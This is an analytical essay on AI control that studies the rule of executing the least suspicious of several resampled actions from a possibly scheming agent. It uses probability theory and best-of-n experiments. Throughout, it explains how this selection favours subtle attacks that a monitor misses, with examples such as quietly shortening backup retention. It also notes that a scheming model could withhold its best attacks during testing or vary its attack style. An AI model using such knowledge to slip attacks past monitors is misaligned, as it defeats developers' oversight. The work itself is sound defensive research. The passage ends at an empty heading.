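# Selection effects when executing the least suspicious of several resampled AI actions

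## What it means to run the least suspicious of several samples

Many organisations now use AI models as agents. A user gives the model a task, such as repairing software, and the model proposes one action at each step, such as running a command or editing a file. An untrusted model is a capable model whose developers cannot rule out that it is trying to cause harm. They fear most a scheming model, which secretly pursues aims they would reject. An attack is an action that serves such aims, such as leaking data or planting a flaw in code. Every other action counts as honest, even if it is clumsy.

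Developers who still want to use an untrusted model's work can have a monitor check each proposed action before it is executed. The monitor gives the action a suspicion score, which estimates how likely it is to be an attack. The system can then ask the model for the same step several times. Under the lowest-score rule, it draws n candidate actions, called samples, executes the one with the lowest suspicion score and discards the rest. Researchers in AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of models that may be trying to cause harm, have examined this kind of resampling and raised the concern that it favours attacks the monitor misses.

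### Why samples differ, and why the rule looks promising

A language model writes in tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes these as chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000. For each position in the text, the model produces a probability for every token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different token early on can lead to a different plan. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, repeated answers can differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to the rounding computers do when they add numbers. Rounding makes the result depend slightly on the order of the additions,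 which changes with the number of other requests on the server. Resampling produces variety deliberately, by keeping the temperature above zero.

The same randomness means that a scheming model may attack in one sample and act honestly in the next, given identical instructions. The attack rate, p, is the probability that a single sample is an attack. A capable enough model might be able to choose p.

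The rule relies mostly on the chance that at least one sample is honest. If a model attacks with probability p and the samples are independent, at least one of n samples is honest with probability 1 − pⁿ. With four samples, that probability is 94% for a model that attacks half the time and 34% for one that attacks 90% of the time. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, start from the same fact about correct answers: a model that seldom solves a problem will almost surely solve it at least once in enough tries. If the monitor works well, an honest sample should usually score lower than an attack. The method is also easy to adopt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of how developers train models on human preferences, notes that choosing among samples by score needs no extra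 training and works with almost any model.

But the pool has to contain an honest sample, and the rule has to pick it. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) writes the chance of success as the product of those two probabilities and shows that they can differ widely. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, a small language model given enough tries produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems, while the accuracy of a majority vote over its answers stayed near 43%.

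The value p has to describe a single step, because averages over many steps can also mislead. Iyengar's model solved the average problem 27% of the time, which would put its success within ten tries at 96% if all problems were equally hard. The measured solve rates gave 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems. An average attack rate of one half can hide similar differences between steps. If the model attacks with probability one half in every sample, four samples include an honest one 94% of the time. If it attacks in every sample on half of the steps and never on the others, four samples include an honest one only half the time.

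### One step with four samples

Suppose an agent has to repair the script that backs up a company's customer database each night, and a monitor scores each sample's suspiciousness from 0 to 100. One sample corrects a wrong file path and scores 12. Another corrects the path and tidies some nearby code, and scores 19. A third loosens file permissions more than the job requires, which is careless but not malicious, and scores 35. The last is an attack that corrects the path but also sends a copy of the database to an outside address, and it scores 78. The system executes the sample that scored 12. If it had picked one of the four at random, it would have had a one in four chance of running the attack.

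A subtler attack corrects the path but also, in a line that is easy to miss, shortens how long the system keeps old backups, so there may be nothing to restore in an emergency. The monitor gives it a suspicion score of 7, the lowest of the four samples, so the rule executes it. A random pick would have chosen one of the three honest samples three times in four. The rule fails here because a low score can mean either that an action is harmless or that its harm is well hidden, and the rule treats both cases the same way.

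Suppose instead that all four samples are attacks, with scores of 84, 66, 41 and 9. An attack will run under any selection rule, so the rule only determines which one. The executed attack scores 50 on average if the pick is random, and always 9 if the rule picks the lowest score. If the developers have also set an alarm for any executed action that scores above 60, random picks trigger it half the time and lowest-score picks never do.

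Sometimes every sample in a pool is bad, even when the model is not scheming. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a model 18 questions that asked for a firm conclusion the supplied evidence could not support, so an honest answer had to admit this. The model wrote five answers to each question, and another model scored them against grading criteria. The top-scoring answer was dishonest on 27.8% of the questions, compared with 44.4% for a random choice, though with so few questions the size of the gain is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 30 percentage points). The top-scoring answer was dishonest only on the 5 questions where none of the five answers was honest.

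### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Whether the rule works depends on whether one measures how often the executed action is an attack, how often it is a subtle attack, or the average suspicion score of the executed attacks. In the pool of four attacks, the rule left the chance of executing an attack at 100%, raised the chance of executing the subtle one from 25% to 100%, and lowered the average score of the executed attack from 50 to 9.

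These quantities can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a model's samples are crude attacks 30% of the time, subtle attacks 2% of the time, and honest otherwise. The monitor rates every crude attack as more suspicious than any honest action, and every subtle attack as less suspicious. With four samples, a crude attack runs only if all four are crude, which happens on fewer than 1% of steps. A subtle attack runs if any of the four is subtle, which happens on nearly 8% of steps.

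| Per 1,000 steps | One sample | Lowest score of four |
|---|---|---|
| Executed attacks | 320 | 86 |
| Executed subtle attacks | 20 | 78 |
| Subtle attacks as a share of executed attacks | 6% | 91% |

A developer should run the least suspicious sample if it has no other defence, but not if it already has an alarm that halts anything as suspicious as a crude attack. Without the alarm, this method cuts attacks by almost three quarters. With the alarm, the 300 crude attacks would have been stopped anyway, so the number of attacks that do damage rises from 20 to 78. The alarm would also sound about 8 times instead of 300, so the developer would have much less reason to suspect the model.

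The monitor in this example is unusually bad at the low end of its scale. If subtle attacks instead tied with honest actions and the system broke ties at random, executed subtle attacks would still rise from 20 to 28 per 1,000 steps, but executed attacks of all kinds would fall to 36, a much better result.

An experiment on robots shows something similar. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a robot-control model propose up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A simulator with deliberately built-in errors predicted the result of each, scored it for safety and progress, and passed the top-scoring one on for execution. Across 60 simulated tasks, the share of runs that broke a safety constraint fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. (With an error-free simulator it fell to 4.5%.)

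In a separate analysis of 40 of the tasks, Khattar and colleagues counted the decisions at which the chosen action broke a constraint although the simulator had predicted no violation. When the errors were in the predicted positions of objects, that count rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Part of the rise may be because the count excludes decisions at which no candidate looked safe, and there were 268 of those with five candidates but none with 75. But under two other kinds of error, where the number of decisions hardly changed, the count still rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42. The violation rates and the counts come from different sets of tasks, so they can't be combined into one table like the one above. Still, together they suggest that with more candidates there are somewhat fewer violations overall but more of the kind the scorer misses.

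### The same procedure as best-of-n sampling

The robot system executes the candidate with the highest score, while the lowest-score rule executes the one with the lowest. Multiplying every suspicion score by −1 makes the least suspicious sample the top-scoring one, so the lowest-score rule is a form of best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one a scorer rates highest. Best-of-n is a standard way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) mention in *ROC-n-reroll* that Anthropic used it for the "high compute" mode of its Claude 4 models.

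Results on best-of-n therefore apply with the terms translated. A correct answer becomes an honest action, a wrong answer that scores well becomes a subtle attack, and the model's accuracy becomes 1 − p. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on a given question, the accuracy of best-of-n depends only on how often the model is right and on the scorer's tradeoff between accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. Under the lowest-score rule, how often an attack runs therefore depends on the attack rate and the monitor's tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms, regardless of how the monitor works internally.

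Yano and colleagues find that typical scores decide the outcome when the number of samples, n, is small, and extreme scores decide it when n is large. A scorer that is right on average can therefore still make things worse after enough draws. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n with an imperfect scorer suffers from reward hacking at large n, meaning that it selects outputs that score well without being good.

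This selection effect doesn't require the model to know the scorer's weaknesses. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that best-of-n only returns outputs the model itself produced. Keeping the high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate the results on the scorer's mistakes. So even if a scheming model doesn't know which of its attacks look innocent, picking the sample with the lowest suspicion score will select the innocent-looking ones if its attacks vary enough.

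The main gap is that in most studies of best-of-n, nobody is trying to fool the scorer, and the wrong answers are accidents. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) carefully measure how selection by an imperfect scorer goes wrong, but they note that their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies" and that the regularities they found may break down for models that are. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2022.

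The theorems take the attack rate and the spread of scores as given, so they hold whether accident or intent produced those values. The measured numbers are less likely to hold for a scheming model, because it can shape its attacks to look ordinary.

Qin and colleagues also ran their test with an attacker, which gives some idea of the size of the difference. They showed a model the grading criteria and told it to get the highest score it could, honestly or not. On 150 questions, it wrote a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as an honest reference answer in 8% to 26% of cases, depending on which model had written the criteria. On a harder set of 45 questions, which included the 18 described above, the range was 36% to 98%. They had picked those 45 because earlier attacks had succeeded on them, so the higher range overstates the danger in general. An untrusted model may also never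 see its monitor's instructions. Even so, similar criteria had picked out the honest answer all 13 times when the model writing the answers had not seen them.

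## Probability theory on what the lowest score selects

One short formula gives the chance that the lowest-score rule runs an attack, and the main theorems about best-of-n sampling build on it.

### The selection formula

Assume for now that the samples for a step are independent and that no two receive exactly the same score. Take the first sample the model produces. The system runs it as an attack if it is an attack, which has probability p, and if the other n − 1 samples all score higher. Call the attack's score s, and let H(s) be the chance that a fresh sample, attack or honest, scores higher than s. The chance that all the others score higher is then H(s)ⁿ⁻¹. Attacks differ in their scores, so the next step is to average this quantity over the scores that attacks receive. The same reasoning holds for every other sample in the pool. Only one of them can have the lowest score, so the n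 chances add up:

chance that an attack runs = n × p × (average of H(s)ⁿ⁻¹ over attack scores s)

The formula gives the expected results for two extreme monitors. If a monitor scores attacks and honest actions alike, each sample is equally likely to score lowest, so the average equals 1/n and the formula gives p, meaning the rule doesn't change the chance of executing an attack. If a monitor scores every attack above every honest action, the formula gives pⁿ, the chance that all n samples are attacks.

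Iyengar proves the same formula for best-of-n sampling, but counts correct answers at the top of the scale instead of attacks at the bottom.

Many monitors give coarse scores, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10, so ties are common. To handle ties, Iyengar sorts the scores into bins. For each bin, Iyengar multiplies the chance that it is the lowest bin containing any sample by the share of attacks among samples in that bin. The sum over all bins is the probability that the selected action is an attack, and it is exact as long as the system breaks ties at random.

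### The limit for many samples

As n grows, the lowest score in the pool moves towards the bottom of the monitor's scale, and the scores in the middle and at the top stop mattering. What remains is the low-end ratio λ: how many times likelier an attack is than an honest action to receive the very lowest scores. Among samples with those scores, attacks and honest actions occur in the proportion pλ to 1 − p. The chance that an attack runs therefore tends to

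pλ / (pλ + 1 − p)

This is Bayes' rule applied at the bottom of the scale, where it multiplies the odds of an attack by λ.

| Low-end ratio λ | Limit if p = 10% | Limit if p = 50% | Limit if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1/6 | 1.8% | 14.3% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 4/3 | 12.9% | 57.1% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 52.6% | 90.9% | 98.9% |

When λ is 0, enough samples eliminate attacks, unless p is exactly 1 and there is no honest action to run. When λ is between 0 and 1, resampling leaves fewer attacks than a single sample would, but more samples cannot reduce the attack rate below a certain floor. When λ is 1, the benefit of resampling eventually disappears as the number of samples grows, even if a moderate number helped. When λ is above 1, a large enough pool is worse than no resampling.

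λ says little about how good the monitor is overall. Suppose a monitor flags 99% of attacks correctly, but the remaining 1% receive the lowest possible score, which only half a percent of honest actions receive. Then λ is 2, and a model that attacks half the time ends up attacking on two thirds of steps if the system draws enough samples.

The limit also requires the ratio to converge. If the more likely kind of action keeps switching between attacks and honest actions as the score falls, the chance of running an attack may never converge. Iyengar notes that no ceiling of this form follows in that case.

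The speed of convergence to the limit depends on how many samples score near the bottom. The best case for a developer is that only honest actions score below some threshold. If each sample has a chance c of scoring below it, Dorner and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong selection from n samples is at most (1 − c)ⁿ. With c at 20%, that bound is 41% for four samples and under 3% for sixteen.

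### Two monitors that give three scores

Two hypothetical monitors show how the formula behaves at realistic pool sizes. Each gives only a low, middle or high score, and an attack with a low score counts as subtle.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A, honest actions | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Monitor A, attacks | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Monitor B, honest actions | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Monitor B, attacks | 40% | 10% | 50% |

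When Monitor A scores samples from a model that attacks half the time, 35% score low, and one in seven of those is an attack. Another 30% score middle, and half of those are attacks. The remaining 35% score high, and six in seven of those are attacks. With four samples per step, at least one scores low on 82.1% of steps. One seventh of those steps run an attack, which is 11.7% of all steps. The lowest score is middle on 16.4% of steps, which adds 8.2%, and high on 1.5% of steps, which adds 1.3%. In total, the system runs an attack on 21.2% of steps.

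Monitor B also gives attacks a higher average score than honest actions (2.1 versus 1.8, counting low, middle and high as 1, 2 and 3). But it gives a low score to 40% of attacks and only 30% of honest actions, so λ is 4/3, compared with 1/6 for Monitor A.

| Samples | A: attacks run | A: subtle attacks run | B: attacks run | B: subtle attacks run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
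| 2 | 33.8% | 8.3% | 45.3% | 33.0% |
| 4 | 21.2% | 11.7% | 50.1% | 46.9% |
| 8 | 15.4% | 13.8% | 55.8% | 55.3% |
| Limit | 14.3% | 14.3% | 57.1% | 57.1% |

With Monitor B, two samples work better than one, four work no better than one, and eight work worse than one. A developer who tried two samples, saw fewer attacks, and then moved to four or eight expecting a further drop would get more attacks than with two.

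With Monitor A, the total falls at every step, while the number of subtle attacks nearly triples. Subtle attacks become more frequent with every extra sample under any monitor that sometimes gives attacks its lowest score, though never by more than a factor of n. A subtle attack runs if at least one sample scores low and the system's random pick among the low-scoring samples is an attack. A larger pool makes a low score more likely but doesn't change the share of attacks among low-scoring samples.

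How much the rule achieves also depends heavily on how often the model attacks. These are the figures for Monitor A.

| Attack rate p | Attacks run, 1 sample | Attacks run, 4 samples | Subtle attacks run, 1 sample | Subtle attacks run, 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 21.2% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 76.4% | 9.0% | 28.7% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 10.0% | 34.4% |

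If a model attacks in one sample out of ten, executing the least suspicious of four samples removes almost four fifths of the attacks and adds relatively few subtle ones. If it attacks in nine samples out of ten, the same procedure removes about 15% of the attacks and more than triples the number of subtle ones. If it always attacks (p = 1), the procedure removes no attacks and only selects for subtle ones.

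### ROC curves

Dorner and colleagues state their results in terms of the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard way to plot a classifier's errors. Suppose an action passes if its suspicion score is at or below some threshold. Raising the threshold lets through more honest actions but also more attacks. For each threshold, the ROC curve plots the share of attacks that pass on the horizontal axis and the share of honest actions that pass on the vertical axis. It runs from the corner where nothing passes to the corner where everything does. A monitor with no information produces the diagonal, because any threshold lets through equal shares of attacks and honest actions.

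For Monitor A, a threshold that passes only low scores lets through 10% of attacks and 60% of honest actions, while one that also passes middle scores lets through 40% of attacks and 90% of honest actions. For Monitor B, the first threshold lets through 40% of attacks and 30% of honest actions, and the second lets through 50% of attacks and 90% of honest actions. When these pairs of rates are plotted, straight lines join the points because the system breaks ties at random.

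Different parts of the curve matter for different pool sizes. With two samples, only the area under the curve matters, which is the chance that a random honest action scores lower than a random attack, counting a tie as half. An attack runs if both samples are attacks, or if there is one of each and the attack scores lower, so the chance of an attack running is p² + 2p(1 − p)(1 − area). The area is 0.825 for Monitor A and 0.595 for Monitor B, which gives 33.8% and 45.3% respectively, matching the table.

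With very many samples, only the slope at the start of the curve matters. Monitor A's curve begins by rising 60 points over a width of 10, a slope of 6, while Monitor B's rises 30 over 40, a slope of 0.75. Each slope is 1/λ, the honest share of low scores divided by the attack share. Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracy of best-of-n converges to a value set by this slope and the model's own accuracy. With the labels swapped, their expression becomes pλ/(pλ + 1 − p). They find the same limit for a system that accepts the first sample scoring below a threshold, as that threshold gets stricter, so the problem at the bottom of the scale isn't limited to the lowest-score rule.

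Between these extremes, accuracy depends on the whole ROC curve. Dorner and colleagues write the accuracy for any n as an integral over the curve. This is the selection formula again, since moving along the horizontal axis from 0 to 1 amounts to averaging over attack scores. They use the integral to show that if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, extra samples can never raise the chance of a wrong selection.

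Concavity here means that a higher suspicion score is always at least as strong a sign of an attack as a lower one. With a model that attacks half the time, the share of attacks among Monitor A's low, middle and high scores is 14%, 50% and 86%, so Monitor A meets this condition. For Monitor B the shares are 57%, 14% and 83%. A low score from Monitor B is a much stronger sign of an attack than a middle one, yet the lowest-score rule prefers actions with low scores. A developer who knew this could treat low and middle scores as equal and choose at random between them, which would lower the limit from 57.1% to 35.7%.

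But the guarantee covers only the total number of attacks. Monitor A's curve is concave, yet subtle attacks still rise from 5% to 14.3%. The theorem is therefore of little use to a developer whose alarm already stops actions with middle and high scores.

Common one-number summaries can hide the difference between Monitors A and B. One such summary is Youden's index, the share of honest actions that a threshold lets through minus the share of attacks it lets through. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that keeps sampling until a pass-or-fail verifier accepts, and proves that the system's shortfall from the best achievable result shrinks linearly as the index rises. The index is therefore a sensible summary for a fixed threshold. At their best thresholds, Monitor A reaches 0.5 and Monitor B reaches 0.4, a seemingly modest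 difference in quality. But under the lowest-score rule, one monitor keeps improving with more samples and the other becomes harmful.

### Competition between the tails

Yano and colleagues analyse best-of-n as a comparison between two extreme values. In the lowest-score version, a pool of n samples contains about np attacks and n(1 − p) honest actions, and an attack runs if the lowest attack score is below the lowest honest score. For large n, a branch of statistics called extreme value theory describes how these minimums behave. They depend on the lower tails of the two score distributions, meaning how quickly scores become rare towards the bottom.

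The early trend and the eventual one depend on different conditions. Going from one sample to two reduces attacks if a random honest action is more likely than not to score below a random attack. With many samples, the effect depends on which distribution of scores, honest or attack, has a tail that extends lower. Each condition can favor either honest actions or attacks, which gives four phases.

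| From one sample to two | With unlimited samples | Typical course as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer attacks | Attacks vanish | Steady improvement |
| More attacks | Attacks vanish | Worse at first, then better |
| Fewer attacks | Attacks take over | Better at first, then worse |
| More attacks | Attacks take over | Steady deterioration |

Yano and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" for a pattern of early gains followed by losses. This pattern is the dangerous one for developers because a small trial looks encouraging.

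As the number of samples grows, the selected action is almost never an attack if λ is 0 and almost always an attack if λ is infinite. Yano and colleagues call the values in between the critical phase. Assuming continuous scores, they expect this phase to be very rare, because with bell-shaped scores it requires the two distributions to be identical. On a coarse scale, many actions of both kinds share the lowest score, so intermediate values of λ are normal. Monitor A and Monitor B are both in the critical phase.

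Bell-shaped (Gaussian) scores give a simple condition for early gains followed by losses. Honest actions must have the lower average suspicion score, and attacks must have the wider spread. The lowest of n draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 ln n) below the mean, where σ is the standard deviation, so a larger pool pulls the lowest attack down faster than the lowest honest action if attacks have the larger σ. At some point the attacks make up the gap between the means:

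(σ of attacks − σ of honest actions) × √(2 ln n) = gap between the means

Solving for n gives the turnover point:

n* = exp( gap² / (2 × (difference between the σ's)²) )

If the gap is 1 and the spread is 1 for honest scores and 1.5 for attack scores, then n* is e², or about 7.

Yano and colleagues call this the scale at which the extremes cross over, not the exact best number of samples. With the same bell curves and p = 50%, the selection formula gives a chance of running an attack that falls from 50% with one sample to 39.5% with two and reaches its lowest value, 35.3%, with five. The chance then rises to 35.7% at seven samples and 39.2% at sixteen. The rule becomes worse than a single draw only somewhere above 60 samples, and at 100 the chance is 54.5%. In this example, the turnover formula therefore approximates the point where further samples stop helping, but it doesn't predict when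 resampling becomes worse than not resampling, which takes many more samples.

The formula is also very sensitive to the spreads. If attack scores have a spread of 1.2 instead of 1.5, n* rises from 7 to about 270,000, and the developer will never see the downturn. Estimating a spread to within 0.3 is not hard for ordinary outputs, but it is much harder for attacks, because the model may hold back its best ones during testing. A model that varies its style of attack also widens the spread without making its average attack less suspicious.

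Unlike a bell curve, a suspicion score from 0 to 100 has a lowest possible value. Yano and colleagues cover this case too, as well as distributions with much heavier tails. When both groups share the same floor, the group whose lowest scores approach it faster eventually supplies the lowest score as the number of samples grows. That group is hard to identify from the bulk of the scores. When Iyengar changed only the assumed shape of the tails in forecasts for software repair tasks, from the observed shape to that of a bell curve, a 5-point overestimate of success became a 7-point underestimate.

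Even when taking more samples makes the selected action more likely to be honest, the improvement may be slow. With a perfect monitor, an attack is executed only if none of the n samples is honest. The chance of this is pⁿ, where p is the chance that a single sample is an attack, so each extra sample reduces it by the same factor. Yano and colleagues show that with an imperfect monitor and bell-shaped scores, the chance of executing an attack shrinks only like a power of n, which means that each tenfold increase in samples divides it by roughly the same factor.

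### Why a small trial cannot settle the matter

Dorner and colleagues prove that a developer who runs the rule with two, four and eight samples cannot safely extrapolate the trend to larger pools without knowing more about the monitor. For any monitor that still lets some attacks through in the limit of unlimited samples, any pool size and any margin of error, however small, there are two other monitors whose results match the first within that margin for every pool up to that size. With unlimited samples, one of the two lets attacks through every time and the other never does.

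The proof changes only the monitor's lowest scores. Suppose two monitors differ only in how they treat the lowest-scoring 0.1% of attacks, which one of them scores below every honest action. Dorner and colleagues show that this difference can shift the chance of running an attack by at most p × n × 0.001. For a model that attacks half the time (p = 0.5) and a pool of eight actions (n = 8), that is 0.4 percentage points, which no realistic trial could detect. To build the monitor that ends up perfect, they instead place some honest actions below every attack.

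Monitor A shows the size of the effect. In this example, one attack in a thousand, drawn from those that previously scored low, is now hidden so well that it scores below anything else.

| Samples | Monitor A: attacks run | With one perfectly hidden attack in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| 16 | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 14.3% | 18.4% |
| 1,000 | 14.3% | 47.9% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% | 99.4% |

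Under the theorem, hidden attacks barely affect what the rule selects from pools of four or sixteen samples. A developer who measures the rule at four samples can rely on that measurement when using four samples, provided the model behaves the same way in both. The danger comes from raising n after measuring. Dorner and colleagues saw a mild version of this on a real arithmetic question, where best-of-n did about equally well with several different scorers up to three samples, but the scorers' results diverged beyond that.

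If the ROC curve is known to be concave, the attack rate at a small n is an upper bound for every larger n. Concavity does not determine how much lower the rate could go, since Dorner and colleagues show that a monitor whose results eventually become perfect as n grows can also have a concave curve. Concavity at the bottom of the scale is also hard to confirm with a test set, because a set of 1,000 attacks has a 37% chance of containing no examples of a kind that makes up one in a thousand attacks.

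### Correlated samples

The analysis so far treats the samples for a step as independent draws with a fixed attack rate. Iyengar, Dorner and colleagues, and Yano and colleagues all assume independence within a single task. Independence can fail in several ways, and their effects don't all go in the same direction.

In the mildest case, described earlier, p differs between steps. The formulas then hold for each step but not for the average p. Suppose a model attacks at a rate of 10% on half of the steps and 90% on the other half, averaging 50%. With Monitor A and four samples, the system runs an attack on 39.3% of steps, compared with 21.2% at a constant rate of 50%. Subtle attacks run on 15.2% of steps instead of 11.7%. If the model attacks in every sample on half of the steps and in none on the rest, resampling leaves attacks at 50% of steps but raises subtle attacks from 5% to 17.2%.

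The monitor's scores can also shift between steps. Some tasks look suspicious whatever the model does, because they involve passwords or deletions. The lowest-score rule only compares samples for the same step, so a monitor's ability to tell risky tasks from safe ones doesn't help here. On software repair tasks, Iyengar measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 when pooling all tasks and 0.75 within a task. A developer who estimates the rule's effect from pooled scores will therefore tend to overestimate it.

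Iyengar explicitly leaves out correlation within a step, giving duplicate and near-duplicate answers as an example. If all four samples are copies of one another, choosing between them changes nothing, and attacks run at rate p, as they would with one sample. If the four consist of two distinct actions, each produced twice, the pool behaves like a pool of two. When actions are duplicated evenly like this, the rule removes fewer attacks and selects less strongly for subtle ones.

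Choosing the lowest score can also favor whichever kind of sample varies more. For example, a bug may have one obvious fix, so that every honest sample is the same few lines, while there are dozens of ways to hide something harmful. With Monitor A, four samples and p = 50% as before, suppose all honest samples for a step share a single score while each attack receives its own. Attacks then run on 26.5% of steps instead of 21.2%, because the honest samples have one chance at a low score and the attacks have several. Subtle attacks also rise, from 11.7% to 12.7%. If instead the attacks all share one score and the honest samples vary, attacks run on only 16.8% of steps. A developer would therefore want to know which kind of sample varies more, and the attack rate and the ROC curve don't show this.

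The monitor's own errors can also be correlated, which limits how much a developer can reduce noise by having the monitor read each sample several times and take a majority vote. Iyengar analyses this for a verifier that accepts or rejects, and finds that voting backfires when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. In an example from the proof, adapted to attacks, 60% of samples are attacks. Of those attacks, 60% fool the monitor on 75% of readings, and the rest fool it on 5%. Among honest actions, 90% always pass and the rest never do. With a single reading, attacks make up 44% of what passes. With a majority vote over very many readings, they make up 50%, because attacks that usually fool the monitor on one reading always win the vote. Repeated readings remove random noise from the scores, but an attack that exploits a consistent blind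 spot keeps its low score however many times the monitor reads it.

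## Experiments that pick the best-scoring of many model outputs

### Shared blind spots and random mistakes

Real scorers often have consistent blind spots. Iyengar analysed public data on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, had written 100 answers to each problem, and eight language models acting as judges had accepted or rejected each answer. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. The average judge accepted 51% of wrong answers, so if the judges had erred independently, only about 15% would have been accepted by six or more.

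Extra judges therefore helped little. A majority vote over nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, accepted 53% of wrong answers, slightly more than a single call did. It also accepted 96% of correct answers instead of 93%, and these changes roughly cancelled out. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call. With 64 candidate answers per question, it raised the share of questions the system answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

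A developer can multiply the miss rates of several monitors to get their combined miss rate only if the monitors' errors are independent. Three monitors that each miss 10% of attacks would in that case all miss the same attack 0.1% of the time, but if they all have the same weakness, the figure is 10%. The results on MATH-500 and GPQA differ so much that a developer would have to measure how much the monitors' errors overlap on the kind of action the agent will take.

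Random scoring mistakes also make selection less accurate. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 512 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A program compared each answer with the known solution, and Hou then flipped some of its verdicts at random. The system returned an answer with a passing verdict. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, and at least one of the 32 was right on 77.2% of questions, the most any selection method could achieve.

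| Grader | Accuracy of best-of-32 | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 77.2% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% | 14% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% | about 0% |
| Checks only the layout of the answer | 21.3% | about 0% |

A grader that is right 90% of the time can still lead to many wrong picks, because wrong answers heavily outnumber correct ones. An average pool holds about 7 correct answers and 25 wrong ones. The grader passes about 6 of the correct answers and 2 or 3 of the wrong ones, and the system can't tell them apart. On a hard question with a single correct answer in the pool, about three wrong answers pass, and the system picks the correct one only 27% of the time.

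As a monitor, this grader would have a low-end ratio λ of 1/9, since it would pass one in ten attacks and nine in ten honest actions. The harm depends on the attack rate. The wrong answers in Hou's pools correspond to a model that attacks in 79% of samples. If that rate held on every step, the limit formula predicts that an attack would be executed on 30% of steps. The measured failure rate was higher, at 47%, because some questions had few or no correct answers. With the same monitor, a model that attacks in 10% of samples would get an attack through on only 1.2% of steps.

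The layout check failed for a different reason. Nearly all of the model's answers, right or wrong, had the required layout, so passing the check was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. A monitor that responded mainly to tidy code and conventional commands would have the same problem.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Selection becomes harmful only when the verdicts are systematically wrong, since flipping up to half of them at random can at most make selection useless. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found systematic mistakes in reward models, which are networks that predict how highly people would rate an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote up to 512 answers per question, and the system returned the one that a reward model called OASST scored highest. On all three sets of questions, accuracy first rose and then fell as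 the number of answers grew.

| Question set | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to answers that merely look careful. In one word problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. The correct answer is 100. The answer ranked first out of 1,000 had four numbered steps but halved David's amount instead of Sarah's, giving 50. On another question, a short, correct answer ranked 976th out of 1,000.

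Part of the fall may come from formatting rather than reasoning. The top-ranked answer to the laundry problem also left out the final line the instructions asked for, and an automatic check could mark even a correct answer wrong for that. Still, a monitor could easily favour thoroughness in a similar way. If it rated actions with detailed explanations as less suspicious, executing the least suspicious of many samples would favour the attack with the most detailed explanation, even if the model didn't write the explanation to deceive.

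Dorner and colleagues tested whether scorers diverge at higher sample counts across whole question sets, as they had on a single arithmetic question. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B answered all the test questions in GSM8K and MATH-500. Two larger models from the same family, with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, each reasoned about every answer and scored it from 0 to 10, five times, and the scores were averaged. On GSM8K, the two scorers gave the same accuracy with few samples per question, but a clear gap opened with more. A developer who compares a cheap monitor with an expensive one at two or three samples might therefore choose the cheap one, then find that it performs worse at sixteen.

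They also tested their theory on individual questions. They collected 1,000 answers to a question, estimated the checker's ROC curve from them, and used the curve to predict the accuracy of best-of-n. The predictions were close, with errors below one percentage point even on a question where the relative error was noticeable. But they estimated the curve from the same 1,000 answers that they then resampled, so although the match is good evidence for the formula, it doesn't show that a curve from one batch of answers will predict accuracy on the next.

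### Wrong answers that vary more

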